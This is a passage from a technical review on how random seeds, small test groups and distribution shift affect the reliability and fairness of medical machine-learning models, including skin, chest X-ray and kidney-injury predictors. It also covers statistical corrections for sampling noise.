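The effect of retraining can look large when a group is small. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which used non-medical images, overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17% across models, while accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. The last two figures are what 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52 would give, so the wider range may reflect a difference of only five pictures. The study also found that changing the seed affected fairness more than changing the training settings did.

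### Later experiments on skin tone

Attia and Mukherjee ran a test that avoids the problem of small groups. They trained networks to recognize melanoma in HAM10000, a public collection of close-up skin photographs from mostly light-skinned patients. They then replaced the skin around the lesion in 342 test photographs with synthetic skin of another tone, leaving the lesion unchanged. A model that uses only the lesion should make the same prediction for the original and altered photographs.

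They also tried a remedy called CAMEO, which makes similar background changes to the training photographs. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds in parentheses.

| Training method | Original photographs | Replaced background | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7 (1.6) | 74.5 (3.1) | 8.2 (3.5) |
| CAMEO | 83.6 (0.8) | 81.5 (1.7) | 2.1 (2.2) |

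Ordinary training lost 8.2 points on average, more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. The weakness therefore seems to come mostly from the pipeline, while its size depends on the seed. Both columns use the same 342 lesions, so a smaller test group cannot explain why the spread between ordinary models nearly doubled. With only five runs, though, an increase this large would occur more than 10% of the time even if the true spreads were equal.

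CAMEO improved accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds by 1.8 to 13.2 points with every seed. Random backgrounds that did not resemble skin worked about as well as realistic skin tones, so the benefit probably comes from making the background uninformative.

Results were less encouraging on real photographs of darker-skinned patients. Attia and Mukherjee collected 100 of these from a public archive, half of them showing melanomas. An ordinary model classified 64 correctly and a CAMEO model 66. A third model classified 82 correctly, although it had scored only 74.3% on the original test. It was trained without background changes but on the full HAM10000 training set, while the ordinary model was trained on a much smaller subset with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so part of the 18-point difference between the third model and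 the ordinary one could be due to the seed. The comparison still suggests that a model can do well on artificial skin tones and poorly on photographs of real patients.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested eight skin-cancer classifiers on 5,000 photographs, 689 of them of skin types V and VI. Each classifier was a simple final layer on a different frozen network. None showed a statistically significant difference between skin types in AUC, sensitivity or false alarms. However, an AUC difference typically had to exceed about 0.074 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models tested, so the tests could have missed a gap large enough to matter in a clinic.

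The team also rechecked the AUC gaps between lighter and darker skin that Daneshjou and colleagues had published for three skin-cancer models. The gaps were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15, but the smaller group had only 207 images, and none of the gaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A true gap of 0.15 would be serious, and finding out whether it exists requires a larger test set.

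### Race and sex gaps in chest X-rays

Chest X-ray collections are much larger, and Lotfinia and colleagues found a race gap in them that hardly depends on the seed. They tested 117 classifiers, one for each combination of nine public networks and 13 findings, such as pneumonia. In one US hospital, 107 classifiers had significantly different false-alarm rates between race groups, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In another hospital, 54 classifiers had significantly different rates, with a median gap of 6 per 100. No classifier had a significant race difference in AUC within either hospital.

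To measure the effect of the seed, the researchers trained a small network further on chest X-rays, using three training methods with three seeds each. The race gap in false alarms differed by a median of 1.3 per 100 between the seeds with the largest and smallest gaps, and by a median of 4.1 per 100 between training methods. These figures are for patients from all hospitals combined, among whom the public networks had a median gap of 21 per 100. Even classifiers built on a network with random weights showed a similar gap within hospitals, so the cause is probably not something that particular networks happened to learn.

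The groups' scores seem to be shifted relative to each other, much as a new camera can shift every patient's predicted risk. In the first hospital, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed findings in 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking each group's decision threshold before retraining, though they did not test correcting it. The seed also had limited room to affect their results, because every run started from the same pre-trained network and ended with a simple final layer.

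A gap between patient groups can persist through retraining and still be specific to one collection of images. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained X-ray models on ten different splits of the data, with training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men in one public collection, even when every training patient was a woman, but better on women in a second collection. Large gaps appeared only in tests on the first collection, regardless of which collection the models were trained on. Something unidentified in those test images or their labels produced the gap. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not remove it.

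*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) gives the strongest evidence that a sex gap can vary with the seed. Forde, Cooper and colleagues fine-tuned a chest X-ray network 50 times from the same pre-trained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the training images. For any one finding, the models' AUCs differed by at most 0.0227, but the gap between men and women in the share of true cases detected varied by up to 22.6 percentage points.

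That figure is the widest range for any finding, measured between the highest and lowest of 50 models. Some findings had little more than 50 male or female cases in the test set, so a single patient could change the result by almost two points. The team also chose a separate decision threshold for each model, which adds variation, and did not estimate how much sampling noise contributed, so the 22.6 points are hard to compare with the median of 1.3 per 100 that Lotfinia and colleagues found with three seeds and much larger groups. Nobody has yet tested 50 fully fine-tuned models on groups of that size.

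### Faults common to many skin models

Some failures appear in every model that a team builds. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained several models to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. Each was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, and all performed about as well as dermatologists or better on standard measures. The researchers describe one model in detail and report similar results for the others.

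One clinic had photographed 79 lesions more than once in the same setting. For 24 of them (30%), some photographs fell above the model's decision threshold and others below it. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, also moved lesions across the threshold. This happened for 16 of 101 lesions in that clinic's collection, and for between 6.5% and 22% across all the test collections. The model was also overconfident. Based on its validation results, it should have been right on 90.7% of the clinic's photographs, but it was right on 77.2%. When tested on two skin conditions absent from its training data, it was as confident that they were melanoma as it was for real melanomas.

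The models differed in their training images and in how training penalized errors, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the faults they all had. Retraining with another seed would probably leave the overall failure rate much the same, but it could change which patients are affected, since two networks might each give inconsistent answers for a different 30% of lesions.

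## A kidney-injury model and the timing of blood tests

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues also retrained a model that uses hospital records instead of photographs. It predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often occurs in people already in hospital for another reason. Doctors diagnose it mainly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter too little. Under the usual criteria, a patient has kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) within 48 hours, or to at least one and a half times its earlier level within a week. By then the kidneys may already be damaged. A warning a day or two earlier would give doctors time to stop a harmful drug or treat dehydration.

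### A prediction every six hours

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published the original model in 2019. Its developers used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. They divided each day of a patient's record into four six-hour blocks and put events with no recorded time into a fifth. A recurrent neural network processes the blocks in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. Every six hours during a hospital stay, it outputs the risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours.

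At the threshold its developers reported, the model predicted 55.8% of kidney-injury episodes and gave two false alerts for every true one. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, reports its AUC as 0.921. A model can rank patients this well and still give many false alerts because kidney injury is rare at any one prediction step. If it follows 20 of every 1,000 predictions, a model that flags half of those 20 and only 2% of the other 980 gives 10 true alerts and about 20 false ones.

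D'Amour and colleagues scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects false alerts like these. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, recall is the share of cases the model flags, and the curve plots one against the other at every threshold. Precision depends on how common the condition is. With 10 cases per 1,000 instead of 20, the same model would give 5 true alerts and still about 20 false ones, so precision would fall from a third to a fifth. The researchers used a normalized version of the score that corrects for such differences, which makes comparisons between patient groups fairer.

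### Physiological and operational signals

A hospital record mixes two kinds of information. Physiological signals, such as a creatinine value of 1.4 mg/dL, describe the patient's body. Operational signals describe how the hospital works. They include the hour a nurse drew the blood and the other tests the doctor ordered with it.

Operational signals can predict kidney injury because doctors have reasons for ordering tests. Most of the veterans had their creatinine measured in the morning, in a broad routine panel. Patients who needed closer watching had extra samples taken at other hours, often with only the basic metabolic panel, a short set of tests covering kidney function, salts and blood sugar. A basic panel at 10 p.m. therefore suggests that someone was worried about the patient. Kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day, so the hour alone predicts little, but it becomes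 informative when combined with the fact that someone ordered a test.

A creatinine of 1.4 means roughly the same thing in any hospital, at least for patients with similar muscle mass, but the meaning of a blood draw at 10 p.m. depends on the hospital's routine. One hospital may draw blood at night only when a patient is getting worse, while another draws everyone's blood in the evening because it is short of staff in the morning. A new shift pattern or a redesigned ordering screen can also change when a hospital draws blood, even if its patients stay the same.

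Relying on ordering habits has a second drawback, even in a hospital that never changes them. Alerts are most useful for patients nobody is worried about yet. Doctors often order a late-night test because they already suspect a problem, so an alert based on the test's timing adds little.

Testing habits also affect the outcome that the model learns to predict. The diagnosis depends on creatinine, so a kidney injury can go unrecorded if nobody tests the patient's blood. A hospital that tests more often will find more injuries, including mild ones. A model that learns from the timing of tests may therefore be learning partly how likely doctors are to look for kidney injury, rather than how likely it is to happen.

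### Fifteen models and two altered records

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the simple recurrent unit and the update-gate recurrent network. The cell controls how much of the running summary the network keeps at each step. On the ordinary test set, the 15 models had normalized areas under the precision-recall curve between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of that range comes from the type of cell, so it overstates the effect of the seed.

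The researchers then altered the test records in two ways, without retraining the models. The first change shifted the time of day of all of a patient's data by a fixed offset. The second made the same shift and also deleted blood tests outside the basic panel. The table shows how each change would affect one blood draw from a made-up patient.

| Version of the record | Time of draw | Creatinine | Other results |
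|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Morning | 1.4 mg/dL | Sodium, potassium, liver enzymes, white cells |
| Time shifted | Evening | 1.4 mg/dL | Sodium, potassium, liver enzymes, white cells |
| Time shifted, other tests removed | Evening | 1.4 mg/dL | Sodium, potassium |

These are contrastive tests, like adding ink to photographs of moles. A model that used only the creatinine value and the patient's other basic results would give the same risk for all three versions. But the 15 models' scores fell when the time was shifted, and fell further when the other tests were also removed.

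D'Amour and colleagues also say the scores were more widely spread on the altered records, and conclude that the models' reliance on timing and test selection depends on both the cell type and the seed. Their supplementary figures only partly support this. Across all patients, the spread was 1.47 points after the time shift and 1.74 after both changes, compared with their reported range of 2.02 for the unaltered records. The spread widened only when the researchers scored each time of day separately.

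The effect might show up by hour and not overall because gains and losses would partly cancel in the total. A model that relies heavily on the time of day could do better on patients moved into one part of the day and worse on patients moved into another. Scores for a single part of the day are noisier because they rest on fewer patients, but those patients are the same before and after the alteration, so group size alone doesn't easily explain the widening. The experiment is still much better evidence that the models used operational signals than that the seed made a large difference to their overall performance.

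### Two models that differ only in their seed

The researchers looked more closely at two LSTM models with different seeds, so cell type can't explain differences between them. They shifted the time, removed the extra tests and counted how many decisions flipped, meaning the risk score crossed the alert threshold in either direction. They counted by patient-timepoint, which is one patient at one six-hour step, so a patient who stays four days contributes about 16.

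The two models flipped different numbers of decisions, mostly at different patient-timepoints. Changing the time of a patient's blood test might therefore remove her alert under one model but not the other, even though the ordinary evaluation would have given the hospital no reason to prefer either model.

The small overlap is weak evidence that the two models use the hour differently. A small change to the input mostly flips scores that were already close to the threshold. Two models with slightly different scores will have different patients near the threshold, so they will flip different patients even if both use the hour in the same way. The difference in the number of flips is better evidence that one model relied more on operational signals, but it could also arise if one model had more scores near the threshold. Comparing how far each model's risk scores moved for all patients, not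 only those who crossed the threshold, would distinguish these explanations. The count also comes from a single pair of models, which isn't enough to establish how typical the difference is.

### Timing carries some physiology

The two alterations are imperfect tests of operational reliance, because the hour of a blood test can also matter medically. Levels of many substances in the blood rise and fall over the day, and meals and drug doses follow a daily schedule. A value that is ordinary at 6 a.m. may be slightly unusual at 6 p.m., so a good model might reasonably treat the two differently.

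Deleting tests raises a bigger problem, because it removes real physiological information along with the clue that a doctor ordered a broad panel. A high white cell count can indicate a serious infection, which often damages the kidneys, and abnormal liver tests also identify patients at higher risk. Even a purely physiological model would do worse without these results. The drop after the time shift alone is therefore the cleaner evidence, and the additional drop after the deletions can't be confidently attributed to operational signals.

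A better alteration would keep every result and change only the pattern of test orders. For example, researchers could compare real patients with similar results at a hospital that had just moved its routine blood draws from morning to evening. This natural experiment would require details of local schedules, which national databases rarely contain.

### Removing the timestamp

In a supplementary run, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the model without the timestamp. The normalized precision-recall area was 0.368, or 36.8 on the 100-point scale, so held-out performance had not suffered. The original model had learned to use the recorded time, but a model without it did just as well on the ordinary test.

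In the earlier example of a lab value and the hour of the blood draw, a model given only the lab value makes the same predictions as model A. Deleting the hour therefore doesn't lower performance on the held-out test, and it rules out model B, which relies on the hour. The developer doesn't need to search for a seed that avoids model B, because no seed can produce a model that uses an input it never receives.

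The time of day is harder to remove from real records. D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamp and could still recover the time of day with 85% accuracy. Other parts of a record can reveal it, since a broad panel of blood tests suggests morning and some drugs are given at fixed hours. A network trained without the timestamp could therefore infer the time and keep using it. The unchanged score shows that the explicit timestamp was unnecessary, but not whether the new model had stopped relying on timing. Repeating the time-of-day comparison with real changes in hospital schedules would answer that question.

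The finding of no loss in performance is also imprecise. The original 15 models differed by up to two points, so one supplementary run could easily miss a loss of a few tenths. A developer who thinks a cue is unsafe should probably accept a loss that small anyway. It is harder to know which cues to remove and to find the other inputs that carry the same information.

### Later tests in other hospitals and among women

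Only 6.38% of the patients in DeepMind's data were women, and its researchers reported in 2019 that the model performed worse for them. Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the problem in a study published in 2022. The university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how they rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 hospital stays in the VA and 165,359 at their own university. Their version, which used 160 decision trees instead of a recurrent network, also performed worse for women at both the VA and the university.

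The team then added ten trees trained on the Michigan patients, who were more evenly split between men and women. This step, the tree-model equivalent of fine-tuning, improved performance at Michigan and largely closed the gap between the sexes there, but it slightly widened the gap among veterans.

Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports AUCs for stage 3 injury, the most severe stage, in which creatinine at least triples or reaches 4 mg/dL, or the patient needs dialysis. Before the update, the AUC was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. Among veterans after the update, it was just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women. These figures come from the Michigan reconstruction, although the article presents them as results for DeepMind's own system, which might have scored differently.

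A gap of 13 points would matter in a clinic. The increase of about one point after the update is much less certain. If women made up the same share of the VA stays as of DeepMind's patients, only about 18,000 of the stays were by women, and stage 3 injury would have occurred in a small fraction of those.

Cao and colleagues compared women with similar characteristics from the two health systems, and the model still did worse for the veterans. They therefore suspect that the VA treats women differently from men, for instance in how doctors monitor them. If so, the operational signals that predict kidney injury in men would be misleading for women in the same hospitals. However, the team reached this explanation by ruling out alternatives, and matching can only account for characteristics in the records. They did not show which signals caused the errors.

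Two intensive-care studies found no such problem. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained an LSTM and a tree-based model on patients of one sex and tested them on the other. Both models transferred well after a correction for how common kidney injury was in each group. In *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026), the AUC was about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes. This may be because intensive-care units take blood from almost everyone at frequent, regular intervals, which makes the timing of a test a weaker sign that a doctor was worried. It could also be because the units treated a more balanced mix of men and women than the VA does.

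Moving a kidney model to another hospital often lowers its performance, regardless of the patients' sex. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a model across six US health systems and traced the deterioration to differences in the risk factors of each population. Physiological signals can therefore also become less informative at another hospital, and a model with all timing information removed might still need adjusting.

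*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 systematic review, describes several models that performed fairly well on new data. A 20-variable decision-tree model performed moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it to local data. An intensive-care model kept an AUC above 0.80 both in later years and in other places. The review concludes that using few inputs and recalibrating locally matter more for transfer than a complex design. That fits the timestamp result, since a model with fewer inputs has fewer incidental cues to use. But the models in the review also differed in their patients and definitions, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of simplicity.

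After the Michigan study, the VA said it was still assessing the different models and had not decided whether any suited a particular use. In 2026, *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* still found a shortage of prospective studies, which follow patients forward while a model is running.

### Repeated seeds in newer record-based models

Developers increasingly start from foundation models pre-trained on very large numbers of patient histories. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) applied one such model, EHR-FM, to patients at Stanford. More than 20% of the medical codes did not match those in its training data until the researchers aligned them. After that, with a handful of local examples, EHR-FM predicted new diagnoses better than a model of similar size pre-trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. This suggests that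 EHR-FM transfers well on average, but the comparison did not vary the seed, so it is unclear whether another training run would do as well.

Changes of region and year are still a problem for recent methods. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on intensive-care patients from the US Northeast and South and tested them on patients from the West and Midwest. In a second dataset, the training patients came from 2012 to 2021 and the test patients from later years. An unadapted model performed much worse than a reference model trained on data from the target setting. Adaptation methods helped by varying amounts, and some were less stable than others. Here too, the experiment measures the effect of the shift but not how much that effect varies between seeds.

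*Coefficient of Variation Masking* (2025) comes closer to the kidney experiment, but in reverse, adding random noise to patients' past lab values and leaving the timing alone. It compared two ways of pre-training a foundation model to fill in hidden lab results. One method hid results at random, and the other took account of how much each test normally fluctuates. The noise raised the average prediction error by 4.7% for the first and 9.8% for the second.

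The researchers take the larger loss as a sign that the second model had learned more from each patient's own history. They are probably right, and for a kidney model that would be better than learning the hospital's testing schedule. However, the second model's performance would also drop more if a new hospital's lab histories were incomplete or unreliable. The main results are averages over three seeds, but the study did not test a change of hospital or year. It suggests that developers can influence which signals a model uses through the design of pre-training, instead of relying on a particular seed.

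*ECG-LabWAS* (2026) compared seeds at two hospitals, though its model reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) rather than health records. The researchers fine-tuned the model with three seeds to recognize which patients had abnormal blood tests. Averaged over its tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.611 to 0.618 across seeds at the original hospital and from 0.623 to 0.627 at the second. Results varied no more between seeds at the second hospital than at the original, unlike those of the tissue networks at the fifth Dutch hospital.

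That average covers 47 tasks at the second hospital, so it can hide a good deal of variation in individual tasks. The three overall scores there had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the seed affected each task independently, the standard deviation for a typical task would be about seven times larger, or 0.014. A hospital interested only in predicting high creatinine would need the figure for that task. The AUCs are also not far above 0.5, the score for random guessing, so the models had learned only weak signals on which they could differ.

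The researchers also checked whether the gap between the heart recording and the blood test mattered. They had trained the model on pairs taken within an hour of each other. For 33 selected kinds of abnormal result, the average AUC was 0.686 on such pairs and 0.682 when they allowed gaps of up to 24 hours. This stability is weak evidence about models whose inputs reflect a hospital's ordering habits, because the check didn't address the time of day and a heart recording doesn't list the tests a doctor ordered. Seed comparisons also exist for models that read clinical notes and models that predict hospital admission, but they mainly concern patient groups and individual risk scores.

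## Separating real differences between seeds from sampling noise

Many of the differences between seeds described so far come from small test groups: 287 retinal photographs, 109 skin cases, and about 50 men or women with a given finding on X-ray. Sampling noise could explain all of these differences, even if no seed produces a better model than another. Two models that disagree about individual patients will rarely make exactly the same number of errors on a small group, even if they would make equally many over a million patients, so the model that does better on one group of 109 may not do better on the next.

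The objection is easy to check in principle, because anyone with the models' answers can calculate how much spread sampling noise alone would produce.

### The spread that chance alone produces

Suppose a developer trains the same pipeline many times, and a share e_i of the runs misclassify case i. In any one run, the error on that case is 1 with probability e_i and 0 otherwise, so it has a variance of e_i(1 − e_i). A model's error rate on n cases is the average of n such errors. If errors on different cases are independent, their variances add up, and averaging divides the total by n²:

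between-seed variance of accuracy = (1/n²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i).

A case adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong. It adds the most, 1/4, when half the runs get it wrong.

If a quarter of the cases are coin flips of this kind and all runs agree on the rest, the sum is n/4 × 1/4 = n/16, the variance is 1/(16n), and the standard deviation is 1/(4√n). The table shows the results for three group sizes from the skin experiment. The last column is the average gap between the best and worst of ten models, which is about 3.1 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

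| Test cases | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap between best and worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4,084 (roughly the whole test set) | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 798 (skin type IV) | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 109 (skin type V) | 2.4 points | 7.4 points |

All the models in this example are equally good, but an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would see a seven-point gap and might well call the pipeline unfair to some patients.

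The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one seed produces a model that handles blurred pictures badly, that model will get many of them wrong together, and its score will fall further than the formula predicts. A larger spread than the formula predicts therefore indicates a real difference between models.

### What thousands of repeated runs show

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) checked the formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. He trained a small network 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and tested each copy on the same 10,000 photographs. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the formula predicted 0.145.

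He then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the rest on the other half. A developer who trained thousands of copies and kept the top scorer would have gained almost nothing on new photographs.

Jordan also proved that a finite test set overstates the true between-seed variance, meaning the variance in accuracy over an unlimited supply of cases. Call the true variance V, and let A be the average of e_i(1 − e_i) over all possible cases. For test sets of n cases drawn at random, the variance a researcher observes is on average

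(1 − 1/n) V + (1/n) A.

A can't be smaller than V, so the observed variance is too high on average, and the excess grows as n shrinks. Rearranging gives an estimate of V without this bias:

estimated V = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i)].

The term in brackets is the observed variance minus the value given by the noise formula, and the factor in front is close to 1 for any sizeable test set. The table shows standard deviations between seeds, in percentage points, before and after the correction. ImageNet is the large photograph collection from the earlier experiments, and BERT is a language model that Jordan fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

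| Training | Observed on the test set | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the fully trained image networks, nearly all the spread between seeds was sampling noise. Briefly trained networks really did differ in quality, and so did copies of the larger BERT, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Both exceptions could apply in medicine, where developers often fine-tune large networks on data from few patients and stop training early.

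For two-class problems, Jordan derived a shortcut that needs no repeated training. It assumes that if 30% of runs call a certain kind of case positive, about 30% of those cases really are positive. The noise variance is then the average error rate divided by 2n. In the coin-flip example, if every run is right about the other three quarters of cases, the average error rate is 12.5% and the shortcut again gives 1/(16n). A classifier that is wrong 20% of the time would have a noise standard deviation of about 3 points on 109 cases. The shortcut predicted the spread almost perfectly across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, but its assumption may well fail on unfamiliar images.

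### Why a new camera is different

Jordan's other exception was distribution shift. He tested 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet on three collections of images that differ from it. The estimated standard deviation of the networks' true accuracy was 0.179 percentage points on photographs from odd angles, 0.181 on artistic renditions and 0.257 on sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary test photographs. It was 0.071 on a newly collected set meant to match ImageNet. On the sketches, a group of 50 networks would typically include two whose true accuracy differed by more than a percentage point.

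Photographs from a camera absent from training are shifted in the same sense. A small seed effect on a held-out test is therefore weak evidence of how much the seed will matter on that camera. The skeptic's argument is strong for images like the training data, but much weaker for images that differ from it.

Jordan's proof suggests how this could happen. It shows that V equals the average covariance between a model's errors on two randomly chosen cases. On familiar cameras, each model's errors fall on scattered borderline patients. If a new camera softens edges, a model that relies on edges will make many errors together, so its errors will covary. Jordan didn't establish the cause in his own networks, but he cites an analysis of a much simpler model in which shifts beyond the range of the training data made behavior depend more on the starting weights, as in the example of the lab value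 and the hour.

The tissue networks differed from one another far more at the unseen Dutch hospital than Jordan's networks did. If errors on the 85,054 test patches were independent, they would give a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, even with a 50% chance of error on each patch. The observed value was 4.9. But the patches came from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a stain and a patient, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The networks clearly differed on those ten slides, but it is less certain how much they would differ on other slides from the hospital.

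### A thousand seeds on intensive-care notes

*On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* (Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021) provides the best medical evidence for the skeptic's view. The researchers used doctors' and nurses' notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of over 40,000 intensive-care patients at one US hospital. One task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, and each of 25 others was to recognize a condition, such as shock or chronic kidney disease. For each task, they trained classifiers built on ClinicalBERT, a language model pre-trained on clinical text, using 1,000 pairs of seeds. One seed in each pair set the order of the data and the other set the starting weights.

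Some seeds gave poor models, so the researchers kept only those whose AUC on a validation set was within 0.01 of the best. On the test set, these models still had very different AUCs for the same patient group, especially for minority groups. A hospital could have picked any of them based on validation performance, and its fairness results would have been quite different depending on which one it picked.

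Some of the groups were small, though. The test set for predicting death included 1,860 white patients, 226 Black patients, 84 Hispanic patients and 49 Asian patients. About 13% of all patients died, which would be around six of the 49 Asian patients. The AUC for that group would then compare six patients who died with 43 who survived, so moving one of the six from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.17.

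Amir and colleagues checked whether the differences between seeds carried over to other patients. They compared each seed's group gaps on the validation set with its gaps on the test set, and found little or no correlation in most tasks. They also tried choosing seeds for fairness, for example by the highest average AUC across groups or the smallest average gap, but none of these rules produced a statistically significant improvement.

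Amir and colleagues also shrank every group in the test set to the size of the smallest. The AUCs for men and white patients then varied about as widely as those for minorities. They concluded that small samples explain much of the extra variation in minority groups.

That conclusion seems right, but neither check rules out a smaller real effect. Suppose the true standard deviation between seeds is 1 point and noise on each set has a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected correlation between the two sets is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, which would look like almost no agreement. The equal-size check has a similar limit, because noise large enough to hide a real difference in one group will hide it in all of them.

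The researchers also repeated about half of an earlier study's fairness tests with 100 seeds. On average, three tasks showed a significant gap in sensitivity between men and women. The share of those tasks that favored men averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between seeds. This large spread is less worrying with so few significant tasks, because one of three switching sides changes the share by a third. Gaps by insurance varied less. Sensitivity differed significantly between patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and other patients in 15 tasks on average, and 94% of those gaps favored Medicare patients, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Some group gaps therefore persist when the seed changes, even in this dataset.

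### A spread that a larger test set did not shrink

The most direct way to separate real differences from sampling noise is to enlarge the test group, because noise shrinks as cases are added while a real difference remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) did this in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* for speech recognition, which isn't medical but where the problem has the same structure. They fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds and measured the gap between accents as the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's.

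Their first test set had 2,333 recordings, with only 51 from one accent. They replaced it with a set of 8,998 recordings, with 1,500 each for most accents. The 95% interval for the ratio, which reflects sampling noise, became nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds changed little, from 1.27 to 1.22, so sampling noise can't have been its main source.

The six models also had nearly identical error rates on held-out speech, differing by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on held-out speech had the highest. The accent ratio mostly followed these differences in overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94, so the seed affected accuracy on unfamiliar recordings in general more than accuracy on any one accent. In a second collection, the gap between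 ethnic groups also varied with the seed but depended much less on overall accuracy. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed mattered less on most measures.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced seed effects to the order of the training data. They trained a small network 50 times to predict income from US census records and tracked the gap in error rates between men and women. Runs with the same data order but different starting weights had nearly the same gap after each pass through the data, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with a correlation of 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different data orders.

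The 0.94 doesn't refute the skeptic, because all the runs used the same test people, and similar models will repeat the same lucky or unlucky guesses about them. More convincingly, the researchers later took the data orders that had given the smallest and largest gaps on a validation set and briefly trained other networks on them. The gap on a separate test set then settled at a correspondingly low or high level. This real effect would have been hard to see in 49 patients, but the test set here held tens of thousands of people.

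Ganesh and colleagues also found that predictions changed most often for the least represented group, high-earning women. A group like this has more cases with e_i near one half, so its score is noisier than the score of an equally large group of easy cases.

If data order matters most, as their result suggests, the retinal and skin experiments may have understated the effect of the seed, because they varied only the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, however, Jordan found that after long training, varying the starting weights alone produced as much spread as varying all sources of randomness together. Experiments that vary both the starting weights and the data order don't depend on knowing which matters more.

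### Gaps between groups, and several images per patient

Fairness reports often give the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. That difference can't be negative, so noise inflates it. If a model serves four groups equally well and each group's accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, the best and worst will appear about 6 points apart on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common measures of disparity share this flaw. For the variance between groups, the inflation equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so it can be subtracted.

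Many researchers calculate an interval for such a measure by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test cases at random many times and recalculating the measure each time. Lum and colleagues warn that this makes the inflation worse, because every redrawn sample contains the original noise plus the noise of redrawing. Their corrected estimator subtracts both. On a public income dataset, differences between groups were significant with the uncorrected measures but not with the corrected one.

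Training many models and keeping the one with the smallest gap causes the same inflation. Much of that model's advantage will be due to luck, which is consistent with how selecting models for fairness failed on the intensive-care notes.

Medical test sets often include several images from the same patient, which complicates estimates of sampling noise. The largest chest X-ray test set used by Lotfinia and colleagues came from a single hospital and held 44,636 images from 11,179 patients. A model that wrongly flags one X-ray will often wrongly flag the same patient's others, so four images of one patient may provide little more information than one. The researchers therefore resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together, and measured how large a gap between groups chance would produce.

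To see what happens without this precaution, they shuffled the recorded race among patients, so any remaining gap was due to chance. A sound test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive about one time in 20.

| Measure compared between groups | False alarms when redrawing patients | False alarms when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 52% |

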